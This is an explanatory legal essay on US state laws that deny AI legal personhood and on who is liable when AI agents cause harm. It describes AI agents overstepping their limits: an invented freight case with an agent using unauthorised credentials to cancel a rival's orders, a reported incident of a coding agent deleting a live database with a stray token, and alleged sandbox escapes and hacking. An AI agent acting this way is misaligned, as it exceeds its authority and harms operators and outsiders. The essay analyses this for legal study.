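# Denying AI Agents Legal Personhood by Statute: Effects on Liability and Accountability

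## Legal personhood, AI agents and what accountability requires

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or owe duties in its own name. Adults, newborn babies, limited companies and cities are all legal persons. The status determines who can own a bank account, sign a lease, sue or be sued. In 2022 Idaho became the first US state to deny this status to artificial intelligence by statute (Matthew Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026), and other states have followed. The practical question is whether these exclusion statutes make it easier or harder to hold someone accountable when an AI system working with little supervision harms somebody.

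Legal personhood has little to do with biology. In a 1972 case about fetuses, New York's highest court said that whether legal personality should attach to something is "not a question of biological or 'natural' correspondence". The jurist Hans Kelsen distinguished more sharply between a human being, which belongs to the natural sciences, and a person, which is a concept of jurisprudence consisting only of a set of rights and duties. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood*, treats Kelsen as the strictest adherent of that position.

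Legal personhood does not depend on consciousness either, since a company feels nothing and can still owe money. In an earlier book chapter, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), Kurki applied the same reasoning to hypothetical AI systems that can act much as people do. If trading partners can rely on such a system to adjust its conduct after signing a contract, contracting with it makes sense, whether or not it experiences anything. Consciousness does not guarantee legal personhood, as US judges have repeatedly refused to treat animals as legal persons even though animals feel pain.

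### Two theories of the legal person

The usual account of legal personhood goes back to John Chipman Gray, who wrote in 1909 that a person is "a subject of legal rights and duties". Gray went on to say that having only rights or only duties would also be enough. John Salmond, in a classic textbook of the same era, wrote "rights or duties" and added that the holder need not be human. Kurki named this the orthodox view, and Liebman treats it as the dominant one. On this view, a legislature could make a computer a legal person by placing a single legal duty on it.

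Courts do not always apply the theory in that form. In 2014 a New York appellate court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person who could challenge confinement, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. That test would also deny personhood to babies, which few people would accept.

Kurki's deeper objection is that the orthodox theory gives wrong answers about who is a legal person under both the interest theory and the will theory of rights. On the interest theory, someone has a right wherever another's duty protects their interests. Anticruelty laws then give dogs rights, so the orthodox theory implies that dogs are legal persons, which judges do not accept. On the will theory, a right is the power to enforce or waive another's duty. Babies have no such power, so the orthodox theory implies that they are not legal persons, although they are.

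Kurki's replacement, the bundle theory, treats personhood as a cluster of separate legal positions, or "incidents". Some are passive and require no ability to act: protection of life and bodily integrity, owning property, not being property oneself, having standing in court, and counting as the victim of a crime or a civil wrong. The active incidents are making contracts and other legal decisions without a representative, and bearing liability for what one does. No single incident is necessary or sufficient. Kurki illustrates this with an infant, Mari, and an adult, Solveig. Someone who injures Mari may owe her compensation, and a representative can sue in her name, but she cannot sign a contract or be held liable for what she breaks. Solveig has both the passive and the active incidents.

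Personhood can therefore be partial. Kurki's *Why Things Can Hold Rights* calls it "a matter of degree". Before the Civil War, American law treated enslaved people as property for most purposes but as persons who could be convicted of crimes and punished. Kurki calls the capacity to bear liability "onerous" legal personhood and notes that a legislature could in principle give an AI system that capacity alone.

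The two theories differ on Virginia's traffic code, which gives a delivery robot on a sidewalk "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Under the orthodox theory, a literal reading makes the robot a legal person. Kurki thinks the clause may just be drafting shorthand for "apply the pedestrian rules here", and points out that the same code refers to the rights of bicycles. Under the bundle theory, even the literal reading would matter little because the robot lacks nearly all the incidents of legal personhood; a driver who crushed one, for example, would presumably compensate its owner.

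Kurki concedes that the bundle theory's flexibility makes its borders vague. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, raise the more basic objection that the law has room only for objects and two kinds of person: fictional persons such as companies, which lawmakers create for convenience, and natural persons, whose rights rest on what they are. They argue that mixed statuses make the law incoherent, and they cite slavery as a warning. The dispute is narrower for questions of liability, since they accept that lawmakers may give a fictional person any rights and duties they choose. At the other extreme, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose splitting up the bundle and giving an AI system only the parts that solve a particular problem. One of their examples is "sanctionability without suffrage."

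The theory of personhood affects how much an exclusion statute prohibits. If having a single duty makes an entity a legal person, then a ban on AI personhood also bans placing any duty directly on an AI system. If personhood is a bundle of rights, duties and capacities, a legislature might deny AI systems personhood but still grant them one part of the bundle, such as the capacity to own a fund for paying claims. A court would then have to decide whether the ban allowed that grant.

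### What AI agents do, and how the law treats them now

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions toward a goal with little or no human direction of each step. Businesses are deploying agents that browse the web, make purchases and deal with customers, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Whoever sets the task describes it broadly in ordinary language, and the agent fills in the missing details, as Burgess explains in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This ability accounts for most of an agent's usefulness, but it also creates a legal problem because the harmful step may be one that no human chose. An agent usually has a developer, which builds the model or the agent, and an operator, which puts the agent to work.

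PYMNTS describes the question of who answers for the harm as wide open, but at present it is never the agent. Liebman reports that no court or jurisdiction has recognised an AI system as a legal person, with one doubtful exception. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to a robot, Sophia, but the government never released supporting documents, and Kurki dismisses the announcement as a marketing stunt. In 2025 a US federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an AI system cannot be an "author" under the Copyright Act, but the ruling interprets one word in one statute and does not set out a general doctrine of legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of "electronic persons", robots that would themselves compensate for the damage they caused. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the EU has since withdrawn both that idea and a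 proposed directive on AI liability.

Injury cases follow the same pattern. In the lawsuits over Toyota and Tesla cars that Alexander and colleagues discuss, the parties dispute how to divide blame among the driver, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain, and the car is treated as an object. In *Garcia v. Character AI*, a Florida case about harm from a chatbot, the plaintiff blames the company, which implied in its motion to dismiss that the user was responsible. An exclusion statute thus forbids courts to recognize AI systems as legal persons, which no American court has done.

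Treating the agent as a thing means that it cannot be liable, but leaves open who is. Some authorities have attributed the system's conduct to the business behind it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September 2026 that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, as reported in PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) discusses a June ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court regarded as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". These examples suggest a direction but little more, because a regulator's remarks do not bind a court hearing a private claim, and the German case concerned text that Google itself displayed, which is very different from an agent breaking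 into somebody's computer.

### The four jobs of accountability

Accountability has four purposes: compensating the victim, deterring harm, identifying who is responsible for the harm, and punishing wrongdoing. A legal rule can serve one of these purposes well and fail at another.

As Kurki points out, holding an AI system liable would not compensate the victim unless the system could also own property with which to pay. An insurance policy or a no-fault fund, by contrast, can pay a victim in full even if no one did anything wrong.

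A sanction deters harm only if it falls on someone who will change their behavior because of it. The obvious candidates are the operator, who controls what the agent can reach, and the developer, who controls how the model behaves. Kurki argues that a goal-directed AI system could itself respond to sanctions, by treating them as a reason not to break the law. Kurki was writing in 2019 about hypothetical systems, and whether real ones would respond this way is an empirical question.

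Accountability starts with identification, because a victim cannot sue a defendant they cannot find. Leibo and colleagues use "addressability" to mean having a stable name or location through which others can find an entity and make it bear consequences. Companies get this through registration, but an agent running on rented servers under no one's name may lack it.

Punishment, unlike compensation, assigns blame, and serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, so a victim may be compensated even when no one can be punished. Zweifel-Keegan observes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that consumer-protection liability covers the actions of autonomous agents, while criminal hacking laws may not.

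A liability gap exists when a person suffers wrongful harm and nobody who can be made to pay is liable for it. The law may make no one liable, or the liable party may be penniless or impossible to find. This is narrower than the "responsibility gap" of the philosophical literature, which for Alexander and colleagues means that the law places responsibility somewhere other than where people believe it belongs. If a company pays in full for an accident that was nobody's fault, there is no liability gap, though philosophers may still worry about responsibility.

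The starkest gap arises when an agent has no owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay its own server costs, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes trying to prevent such cases through a registry that would refuse any agent without a clear owner. An agent that lost its owner would also lose its authority to act. The scheme still leaves open whether the law should ever recognise an ownerless agent as a person.

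Supporters of AI personhood want it chiefly to fill gaps of this kind by supplying a defendant where there was none, while opponents expect it to create such gaps. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the main danger as a liability shield that lets developers and deployers blame the machine, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns of people who "hide behind synthetic fronts". Both predictions can be correct because they concern different victims. A new defendant with some assets helps a victim who had nobody to sue, but it hurts a victim who had a solvent company to sue, if the law redirects the claim to the machine.

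### The freight case

The freight case is an invented example for testing these arguments against the same facts. A freight broker with $5 million in assets runs an AI agent built on another company's model. The broker tells the agent to find cheap freight. The agent uses credentials that nobody gave it, enters a rival's booking system and cancels orders, and the rival loses $2 million. Nobody told the agent to do this or expected it to.

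Something similar to the first half of this story happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment there. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it without being asked. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud hosting in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume holding the live database. The deletion erased three months of customer data in nine seconds, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). The founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and Claude, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. The freight case differs in that the agent harms an outsider, who never agreed to deal with it and had no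 say in how the broker set it up, whereas the PocketOS agent destroyed its own operator's data.

The broker is the operator here and the model company is the developer. The rival knows who the broker is, and the broker could pay the whole $2 million and have $3 million left. There is a liability gap if no rule of law makes the broker or the developer pay for an act that neither of them chose. The rival would recover nothing by suing the agent, with or without an exclusion statute, because the agent owns nothing. On these facts, the statute affects the rival's compensation only if treating the agent as a person would have changed what the broker or the developer owes. Punishment looks harder, since breaking into a computer system is normally a crime only if someone intended it, and no human intended this.

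Much of that depends on the broker being solvent and easy to find. If the broker had $50,000 in assets instead of $5 million, the rival would bear nearly all of the loss even if it won the lawsuit.

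## What the exclusion statutes say and what they change

Four US states have passed exclusion statutes: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. All four are short, and none contains a rule about who pays when an AI system causes harm. Any effect on a victim's claim must come from the exclusion itself, so small differences in wording matter.

### The four enacted laws

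Section 5-346 of the Idaho Code is two sentences long, and *Idaho Legislation*, by Blomquist, Long and Gladd, reprints it in full. One sentence provides that AI, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of ...". The other preserves the status of cities, companies and other entities that Idaho recognised before July 1, 2022. Legislators put the section in the chapter on parties to lawsuits, which suggests that its main purpose is to settle who can sue and be sued.

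The sentence about companies fixed a drafting mistake. Liebman recounts that the original bill excluded "animals" and "inanimate objects" without qualification, which would have covered human beings and arguably companies. The sponsor, Republican representative Tammy Nichols, returned to the committee six days later with a corrected version. Read literally, the new clause does not protect a company formed in 2023, because that company did not exist before July 2022. The sensible reading is that the clause protects kinds of entity that existed before then, which includes new companies but not a new kind of entity built around an AI system.

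North Dakota's law is milder than the bill first proposed. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, as introduced, denied AI both personhood and "any right personhood entails". It did the same to corporations and government bodies, except those that the state already recognized. The sponsor, Cole Christensen, later offered to take corporations and governments off the list. The Senate Judiciary Committee went further and replaced the entire bar with an amendment to the state's general definition of "person", which covers individuals, organizations and governments, according to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023). The enrolled text excludes AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" from that definition. The House passed this version by 85 votes to 5, and it took effect on April 12, 2023, according to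 LegiScan's *ND HB1361* (2023).

Utah's statute is the most carefully drafted of the four. Under chapter 63G-32 of the Utah Code, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI or any of ten other categories, including bodies of water and weather. "Governmental entity" covers the courts, the Legislature, the legislative bodies of local governments, and any other state or local body with power to decide cases or make rules. It does not cover private parties, so two people could agree to treat a chatbot as their business partner, but no Utah court could enforce the chatbot's share.

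Utah is also the only one of the four to define personhood, as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual". The last phrase shows that the drafters expected companies to remain persons, although the chapter has no saving clause like Idaho's. It also prevents a judge from giving an AI system the lesser status of a company. The chapter defines "land" and "body of water" but not "artificial intelligence".

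Tennessee's Public Chapter 781 changes the definition of "person" throughout the Tennessee Code. According to a summary of the enacted version by the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy, the word does not include AI, a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. The text introduced in the Tennessee General Assembly also confirmed that corporations, firms, companies and associations are persons. FastDemocracy's page on the Senate bill shows that the sponsors had wanted to define "human being", "life" and "natural person" as well, but the summary of the enacted law mentions only "person". The Senate passed the measure 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, both in April 2026.

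Counts of these laws differ because people disagree about whether a definition is an exclusion. Liebman counts two, Idaho's and Utah's. He leaves out North Dakota's because it is a general definition, which courts use to read other statutes, whereas the Idaho and Utah laws prohibit something. He also leaves out a 2020 Florida law that stops local governments from granting rights to nature, because it only reserves that decision to the state. The Florida law does not concern AI. Tennessee was just finishing its bill when his article appeared in April 2026, and the bill would not count by the same reasoning. Including definitions brings the total to four, with North Dakota and Tennessee joining Idaho and Utah.

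### Bills in other states

Oklahoma came closest to being the fifth state with such a statute. House Bill 3546, by Republican representative Cody Maynard, would affirm that AI systems and algorithms may not receive legal personhood under the state's constitution or laws, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026). The House passed it in March 2026, and LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* (2026) shows a further referral on April 1. The latest action in LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) is from April 21, when the bill reached "General Order", the list of bills awaiting a floor vote. Oklahoma's constitution ends the regular session in May, so the bill appears to have died on that list.

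Ohio and Missouri legislators have tried to do more. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* declares AI systems "nonsentient", denies them any form of legal personhood, and forbids them to marry, own property or serve as company officers. Any assets associated with an AI system would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill also makes owners, users and sometimes developers liable for harm. It defines "emergent properties" as behavior that an AI system's creators did not program or anticipate, which is the problem in the freight case. But Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, points out that the bill never uses the term again.

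Representative Claggett introduced the Ohio bill in September 2025, and Strohacker's analysis the following month lists no further step. The two-year session is in its last weeks, and a bill that has not passed when it ends will have to be reintroduced. Much of the bill's language is older. *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, the Missouri House of Representatives' summary of a 2025 bill, contains the same declaration of non-sentience and ban on marriage. A successor bill in the Missouri House shares Ohio's rules on companies that use subsidiaries to avoid paying for AI harm. Missouri has enacted neither bill. Wisconsin legislators have also had a proposal, Assembly Bill 959.

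The newest proposal comes from Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky. In September 2026 she announced legislation to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be used as a shield against criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

These measures follow three designs. Some bar anyone, or any public body, from granting or recognising AI personhood. Others define "person" to exclude AI throughout a state's statutes. The most detailed design combines a bar with rules on who is liable instead of the AI.

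| Measure | Design | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho Code 5-346 | Bar | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota HB 1361 | Definition | In force since April 2023 |
| Utah Code 63G-32 | Bar | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee Public Chapter 781 | Definition | Became law in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 | Bar | Passed the House; no recorded action after April 21, 2026 |
| Ohio HB 469 | Bar with liability rules | Introduced in September 2025 |
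| Missouri HB 1462 and successor | Bar with liability rules | Not enacted |
| Kentucky proposal | Exclusion with a rule on criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

No state has yet enacted a bar on AI legal personhood that includes liability rules. The laws in force all establish that the AI system is not responsible, so courts must rely on older law to decide who is.

### What a judge can no longer do

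Suppose the rival in the freight case sues in Utah for its $2 million and names both the broker and the agent as defendants. The judge has to dismiss the claim against the agent, because a judgment would impose a person's obligations on it. The rival loses nothing from the dismissal, since the agent has no money.

The exclusion does more when the broker tries to shift blame to the agent. In several states, including Utah, a jury can assign part of the fault to someone who is not a party to the case, and the defendants then pay only for their own share. If the jury put half of the fault on the agent, the broker would owe $1 million and nobody would pay the other million. That argument depends on treating the agent as someone who can be legally at fault, and Utah's exclusion gives the judge a clear reason to refuse. The argument would probably have failed anyway, but the statute clearly helps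 the victim here.

Utah judges also can no longer extend personhood case by case. Common law, the body of rules that judges develop through their decisions, has always left some room for this. If an agent's owner had died and the agent still controlled a well-funded account, for example, a judge might have declared the agent a person so that a victim could sue it and collect. Utah's statute forbids that, and Idaho's appears to.

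North Dakota and Tennessee instead define the word "person" as it is used in their statutes, and Liebman classes such provisions as rules of interpretation. Such definitions can also give way to context. The federal definition of "person", for example, does not apply where "the context indicates otherwise". A Tennessee judge who wanted to recognise an AI system as a person under common law would face a strong indication that the legislature disapproved, but no express prohibition.

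The definitions also create a difficulty for victims, because many statutes impose liability on any "person" who does a certain thing. For example, a statute might let a business sue any person who enters its computer system without permission. In the freight case, the agent entered the rival's system. Under Tennessee's definition the agent cannot be the "person", so the rival must show that the broker entered the system through the agent. The broker will answer that it never sent the agent there. The rival would have faced the same answer before 2026, since no court was treating software as a person, but the definition makes that answer harder to overcome.

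The statutes leave nearly everything else the same. The rival can still argue that the broker was careless in how it set up the agent, or that the developer sold a defective product. The broker can still reply that it did not choose what happened and that nobody could have foreseen it. That reply is the most likely way for a business to escape paying, and it does not depend on personhood, since a defendant can make it about a machine as easily as about a person.

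The bars' reach beyond lawsuits is uncertain. Liebman tests them against the bundle theory and finds three possible readings. The first forbids giving an AI system any of the legal positions in the bundle, but both states already protect animals from cruelty, Utah lets a pet benefit from a trust, and the bars repeal none of this. The second forbids only giving it the complete set, which rules out very little, because babies lack parts of the set and are still persons. The third forbids giving it enough positions to make it a person, but nobody knows how many that is. Liebman calls the statutes "hopelessly vague" under the bundle theory and asks whether a city could tax an AI system without breaking the law.

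That judgment is a little harsh on Utah, whose legislators gave some guidance. Senator Michael Kennedy said during the hearings that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "proliferate" without making it a person. The sponsor, Walt Brooks, told the House that the legislature could enhance the rights of a lake or stream, and had done so before. If the bar allows lakes to have single rights, it should allow AI to have them too. It would then permit a later statute that set aside a fund in an AI system's name to pay claims, though a court could not create such a fund on its own initiative.

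### Why legislators passed them

The sponsors' best argument is that nobody should be able to use a machine to avoid responsibility. This argument is recent, and the histories of the earlier laws are mostly about animals, rivers and religion.

In Idaho, Nichols told the Senate committee that the agriculture industry had raised the subject because it worried that personhood for animals would interfere with its business. At the first House hearing, weeks earlier, she had warned of an oak tree in Georgia that supposedly owns itself. Asked for examples of harm at the second House hearing, she cited an orangutan named Sandra who had moved from Argentina to Florida, and a planned robot brothel in Texas, the only example that involved machines. Nichols said the brothel's backers were preparing to give the robots workers' rights, but Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed such rights. In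 the Senate debate, Senator James Patrick said he loved a tractor and a car, "but they don't count".

Utah's debate was about the environment. Brooks laughed at the idea when a constituent suggested it, but after looking into it he concluded that environmentalists were using personhood "as a weapon". Six residents spoke against the bill at the first hearing, including an advocate for the shrinking Great Salt Lake, and one cited a poll in which 60 percent of Utahns favored a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the lake. In Liebman's account, the supporters talked about lakes, cows, elephants and the definition of a human being, and hardly mentioned AI. Across the two states, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for the bills and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against.

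Religion was more prominent in North Dakota. Several residents sent the committee the same sentence, warning that human rights for computers, animals and nature would degrade "our unalienable rights given to us by God". The North Dakota Family Alliance made a similar argument, but the director of the North Dakota Catholic Conference spoke against the bill. Christensen, the sponsor, said that an article about legal personhood for nature had prompted the bill. Christensen had also read that AI might qualify as an inventor if legislators allowed it.

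One North Dakota witness, electrical engineer Richard Jensen, did raise accountability, noting that AI systems are as easy to copy as a file. He described the liability gap, writing that if there is "no person and bank account to sue," an AI could do harm with no liability and its builder would face no consequences. Jensen wanted to keep the builder as the defendant, but neither the original bill nor the version that passed ensured that.

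By 2026 the emphasis had shifted to accountability. In *Machines Are Tools. People Are Persons*, a post written while Tennessee's bill was in committee, the House sponsor, Michele Reneau, argued that responsibility has to stay with human beings because an AI system "cannot be jailed" and "cannot stand trial". The older themes also remained. In the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, the Senate sponsor, Mark Pody, spoke of a line between AI and "God-created life".

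In Oklahoma, Maynard combined the same two ideas, arguing that the bill would keep AI from being used to "avoid accountability under our laws" and that rights come from the Creator (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee*, 2026). According to Morgan's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bills preventing AI from obtaining “personhood status”* (2026), the aim is to stop people from shifting blame for unlawful acts onto technology.

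Opponents of AI personhood warn that it could shield defendants from liability. The exclusion statutes rule out that defense in advance, which has little downside. However, no American court has accepted the defense, and defendants can still try to avoid liability in other ways, such as by blaming the user.

Kentucky's proposal has a similar limit. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes its aim as ensuring that people do not escape criminal responsibility just because they used AI to carry out the crime. Someone who deliberately uses software to commit fraud is already guilty of fraud. A rule about people who use AI criminally does not address the hard case of the broker who never intended a crime.

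### Do the laws settle the question too early?

Critics object that the states have permanently settled a question that has barely arisen. The way Idaho and Utah passed their bills lends this objection some support. Idaho's first bill declared an emergency, though Nichols conceded that nobody in the state was seeking personhood for nonhumans and called the bill "proactive". Utah's Senate passed its version without floor debate. Neither legislature heard much about what AI systems could do or how people harmed by AI would recover their losses.

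The exclusion laws are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature can repeal any of them by majority vote, or override one without repealing it by passing a more specific law. Utah's law names the Legislature among the bodies it binds, but a legislature generally cannot bind its successors. In practice, the laws restrict courts, agencies and local governments.

Reneau sees that as the purpose. If the law is silent, she argued, courts rather than elected representatives will decide whether advanced AI systems qualify as persons. Liebman disagrees. Judges have repeatedly told animal advocates to take their case to the legislature, and he thinks the inaccurate examples in the record in Idaho and Utah show why judges should be less deferential. Both have a point. Legislators can weigh insurance, taxation and company law together, which a judge with one case cannot do, but the judge has to deal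 with an actual victim.

Repeal is also harder in practice than in theory, because someone has to ask for it and an AI system cannot vote or lobby. The academic Linda Halsey has urged Idaho to repeal its AI provision because, she argues, it conflicts with the status of companies that operate through AI, but Idaho has not done so.

For liability, though, the reply is strong, because a mistaken exclusion is easier to undo than a mistaken grant of personhood. Repealing a bar disturbs nobody's property, whereas withdrawing personhood from AI systems that had spent ten years signing contracts, holding money and borrowing would leave creditors and trading partners unsure who owed them what. In the meantime, a legislature that wants to help victims can require insurance or set up a compensation fund without granting personhood.

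Some opponents of AI personhood would welcome a permanent exclusion. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would not have the right sort of consciousness for personhood, partly because frontier systems increasingly operate as swarms. If they are wrong about consciousness, the exclusion statutes could cause a moral wrong that no compensation scheme would repair. This is the more serious version of the objection, but it concerns what people might owe to AI systems, not who pays the freight broker's rival.

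In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that litigates on behalf of animals, sued Utah in the only known attempt to overturn a bar in court. It argued that the statute violated several provisions of the state constitution, including the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 as non-justiciable, meaning that a court could not properly decide the dispute, and so left the constitutional arguments unanswered. Liebman, writing almost a year later, mentions no appeal. The separation-of-powers argument could return in an AI case because it concerns whether a legislature may tell judges what they can recognise, whatever the entity.

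### Persons recognised elsewhere, and federal law

Several supporters of these laws feared that personhood granted elsewhere would carry over into their states. Jensen warned North Dakota that an AI system with personhood in South Dakota would have rights across the border. Nichols told Idaho legislators that Sandra the orangutan had brought her personhood to Florida under an agreement. Liebman found that no such agreement existed and that an Argentine appeals court had already vacated the ruling that made Sandra a person.

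If another state made AI systems legal persons by statute, a Utah court could probably still apply Utah's ban on AI personhood. The US Constitution requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to the laws and court judgments of the others, but the Supreme Court applies this much more strictly to judgments than to statutes. A state can usually apply its own law to a matter within its competence. A foreign country's grant of personhood would have an even weaker claim to recognition, because the clause does not cover foreign countries and recognizing their laws is a matter of courtesy.

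A judgment from another state is harder for a Utah court to refuse. Suppose another state had made the freight agent a person with its own $2 million fund, and the broker had gone bankrupt. The rival could not sue the agent in Utah, where courts are not allowed to recognise its obligations. It would have to sue in the state that recognises the agent, and it could collect there if the fund was there. If the fund was in a Utah bank, the rival would have to ask a Utah court to enforce the judgment. The Constitution would require the judge to enforce it, but state law would forbid recognising the debtor. The Constitution prevails over a state statute, so the rival ought to win. But the statute, whose later defenders wanted more accountability, would have made the rival pay for a second set of lawyers.

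Federal law could displace the exclusion statutes in two ways. Congress could make AI systems persons for some federal purpose, and state courts would have to accept that in federal claims. Congress could also preempt state AI laws, overriding them in favor of a national rule. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year halt on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone cannot cancel a state statute.

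Whether a federal law would preempt an exclusion statute depends on the federal law's wording. A ban on state laws that "regulate AI systems" is a poor fit for the laws in Idaho, Utah, North Dakota and Tennessee, which instruct courts and officials or define a word, and require nothing of anyone who builds or uses AI. Ohio's bill is much more vulnerable to preemption because it would impose duties of oversight, safety and incident reporting on owners and developers. A broad federal law might therefore leave the bare exclusions in force while removing the liability rules that would determine whom a victim could sue.

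## Suing the operator or developer: negligence and product liability

Because the agent cannot be a defendant, the rival in the freight case has to sue the broker, the developer or both. The two obvious grounds are negligence and product liability. Negligence law makes people pay for harm that their carelessness causes. Product liability makes a company pay for injuries caused by a defective product it sells, often without proof of carelessness. Neither depends on whether whatever caused the harm is a person, and courts have applied both to boilers, ladders and cars for generations. Vicarious liability is a separate route, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even when the employer was not careless.

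### Was the broker careless?

To win in negligence, the rival must prove that the broker owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind.

The duty of care is broad, at least for physical harm. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California senators, summarizes the state's rule that people are responsible for injuries that result from "want of ordinary care or skill in the management of their property". An AI agent easily counts as property that a business manages, and an exclusion statute slightly strengthens that classification by confirming that the agent is not a person.

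Breach is harder, because it depends on which precautions were reasonable. The broker could have kept the agent away from stray credentials, or required a human to approve any cancellation. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

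Suppose it would cost the broker $20,000 a year to keep the agent reliably away from every credential not on an approved list. If the yearly chance of a $2 million intrusion is 2 percent, the expected loss is $40,000, and the broker was careless not to spend the money. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected loss is only $10,000, so the broker behaved reasonably and the rival bears the whole $2 million. That result is deliberate, since negligence law compensates only for harm that was worth preventing. For AI agents, this calculation is mostly guesswork because nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of harm.

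Autonomy complicates foreseeability more than any other issue. In negligence, the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it came about need not be. Someone who leaves a bonfire unattended, for example, need not foresee which fence will burn. This rule weakens the argument in *Operational Agency* that an agent's independence obscures what its users and makers could foresee. The paper draws on the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 that the manufacturer of a learning machine cannot in principle predict its behavior.

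The two sides will therefore describe the same event at different levels of detail. The broker will say that nobody could have expected the agent to find a particular credential, enter a particular competitor's system and cancel its orders. The rival will say that an agent with a broad goal and wide access was always likely to exceed its authority. By late 2026 the rival has the stronger argument. In the PocketOS deletion in April, an agent similarly used a token it had come across by accident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five AI companies, alleges that hundreds of agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI in July and hacked a third-party platform. It also alleges that agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and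 sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The suit asks for an injunction, not damages, and no court has ruled on its allegations. But a business that deploys an agent after such reports will struggle to claim that nobody could have expected an intrusion, a defense that would have been much stronger in 2023.

Causation is easier to prove than many writers suggest. The cancellations happened only because the broker set the agent to work. The rival must also show that its loss resulted from the broker's failure to take a particular precaution. Failing to keep logs, for example, may be careless, but logs would not have stopped the intrusion.

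The broker's best remaining argument on causation is that an intervening act broke the chain. Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant when another person's free and deliberate act comes between the carelessness and the harm. If the agent were a person, the broker could argue that the agent's decision to use the credentials was such an act. An exclusion statute weakens this argument by giving a judge a reason to treat the agent's "decision" as the behavior of the broker's equipment.

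### Which company failed?

When a model causes harm, several companies may have helped build or supply it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) describe one company training a model, another adapting it for a purpose and a third offering it to users. They argue that each company's duty should depend on its role, as it does when several firms make a finished product together.

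That is sensible, but it gives the rival little help in deciding whom to blame. The broker will say the model should never have used credentials nobody gave it. The developer will answer that the broker gave the agent too much access and no supervision. If the rival's own security was poor, both can point to that, and in most states the poor security would reduce what the rival recovers.

The rival can sue both the broker and the developer, and American procedure lets it demand their logs, instructions and test results before trial. Those records matter more here than in an ordinary accident because they may be the only evidence of what the agent did and why. If they show that the broker ignored a warning, or that the developer knew its model collected credentials, the case is an ordinary one. But if each company took reasonable steps and the combination still failed, negligence law makes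 nobody liable, even though the companies involved are known.

### Losses that are only money

The rival also faces a general obstacle in negligence law. In most American states, a careless defendant does not have to compensate a stranger for purely economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the plaintiff's body or property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers because of a huge gas leak nearby. The court feared that liability would otherwise have no clear limit.

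In the freight case, the rival's $2 million in lost business looks purely economic, but the agent also entered the rival's own booking system and changed its records. If the altered records count as damaged property, the rival can claim the lost business as a consequence of that damage. Courts disagree about whether data is property for this purpose. A claim against a solvent and careless broker could depend on this question, which no law granting or denying AI personhood would affect.

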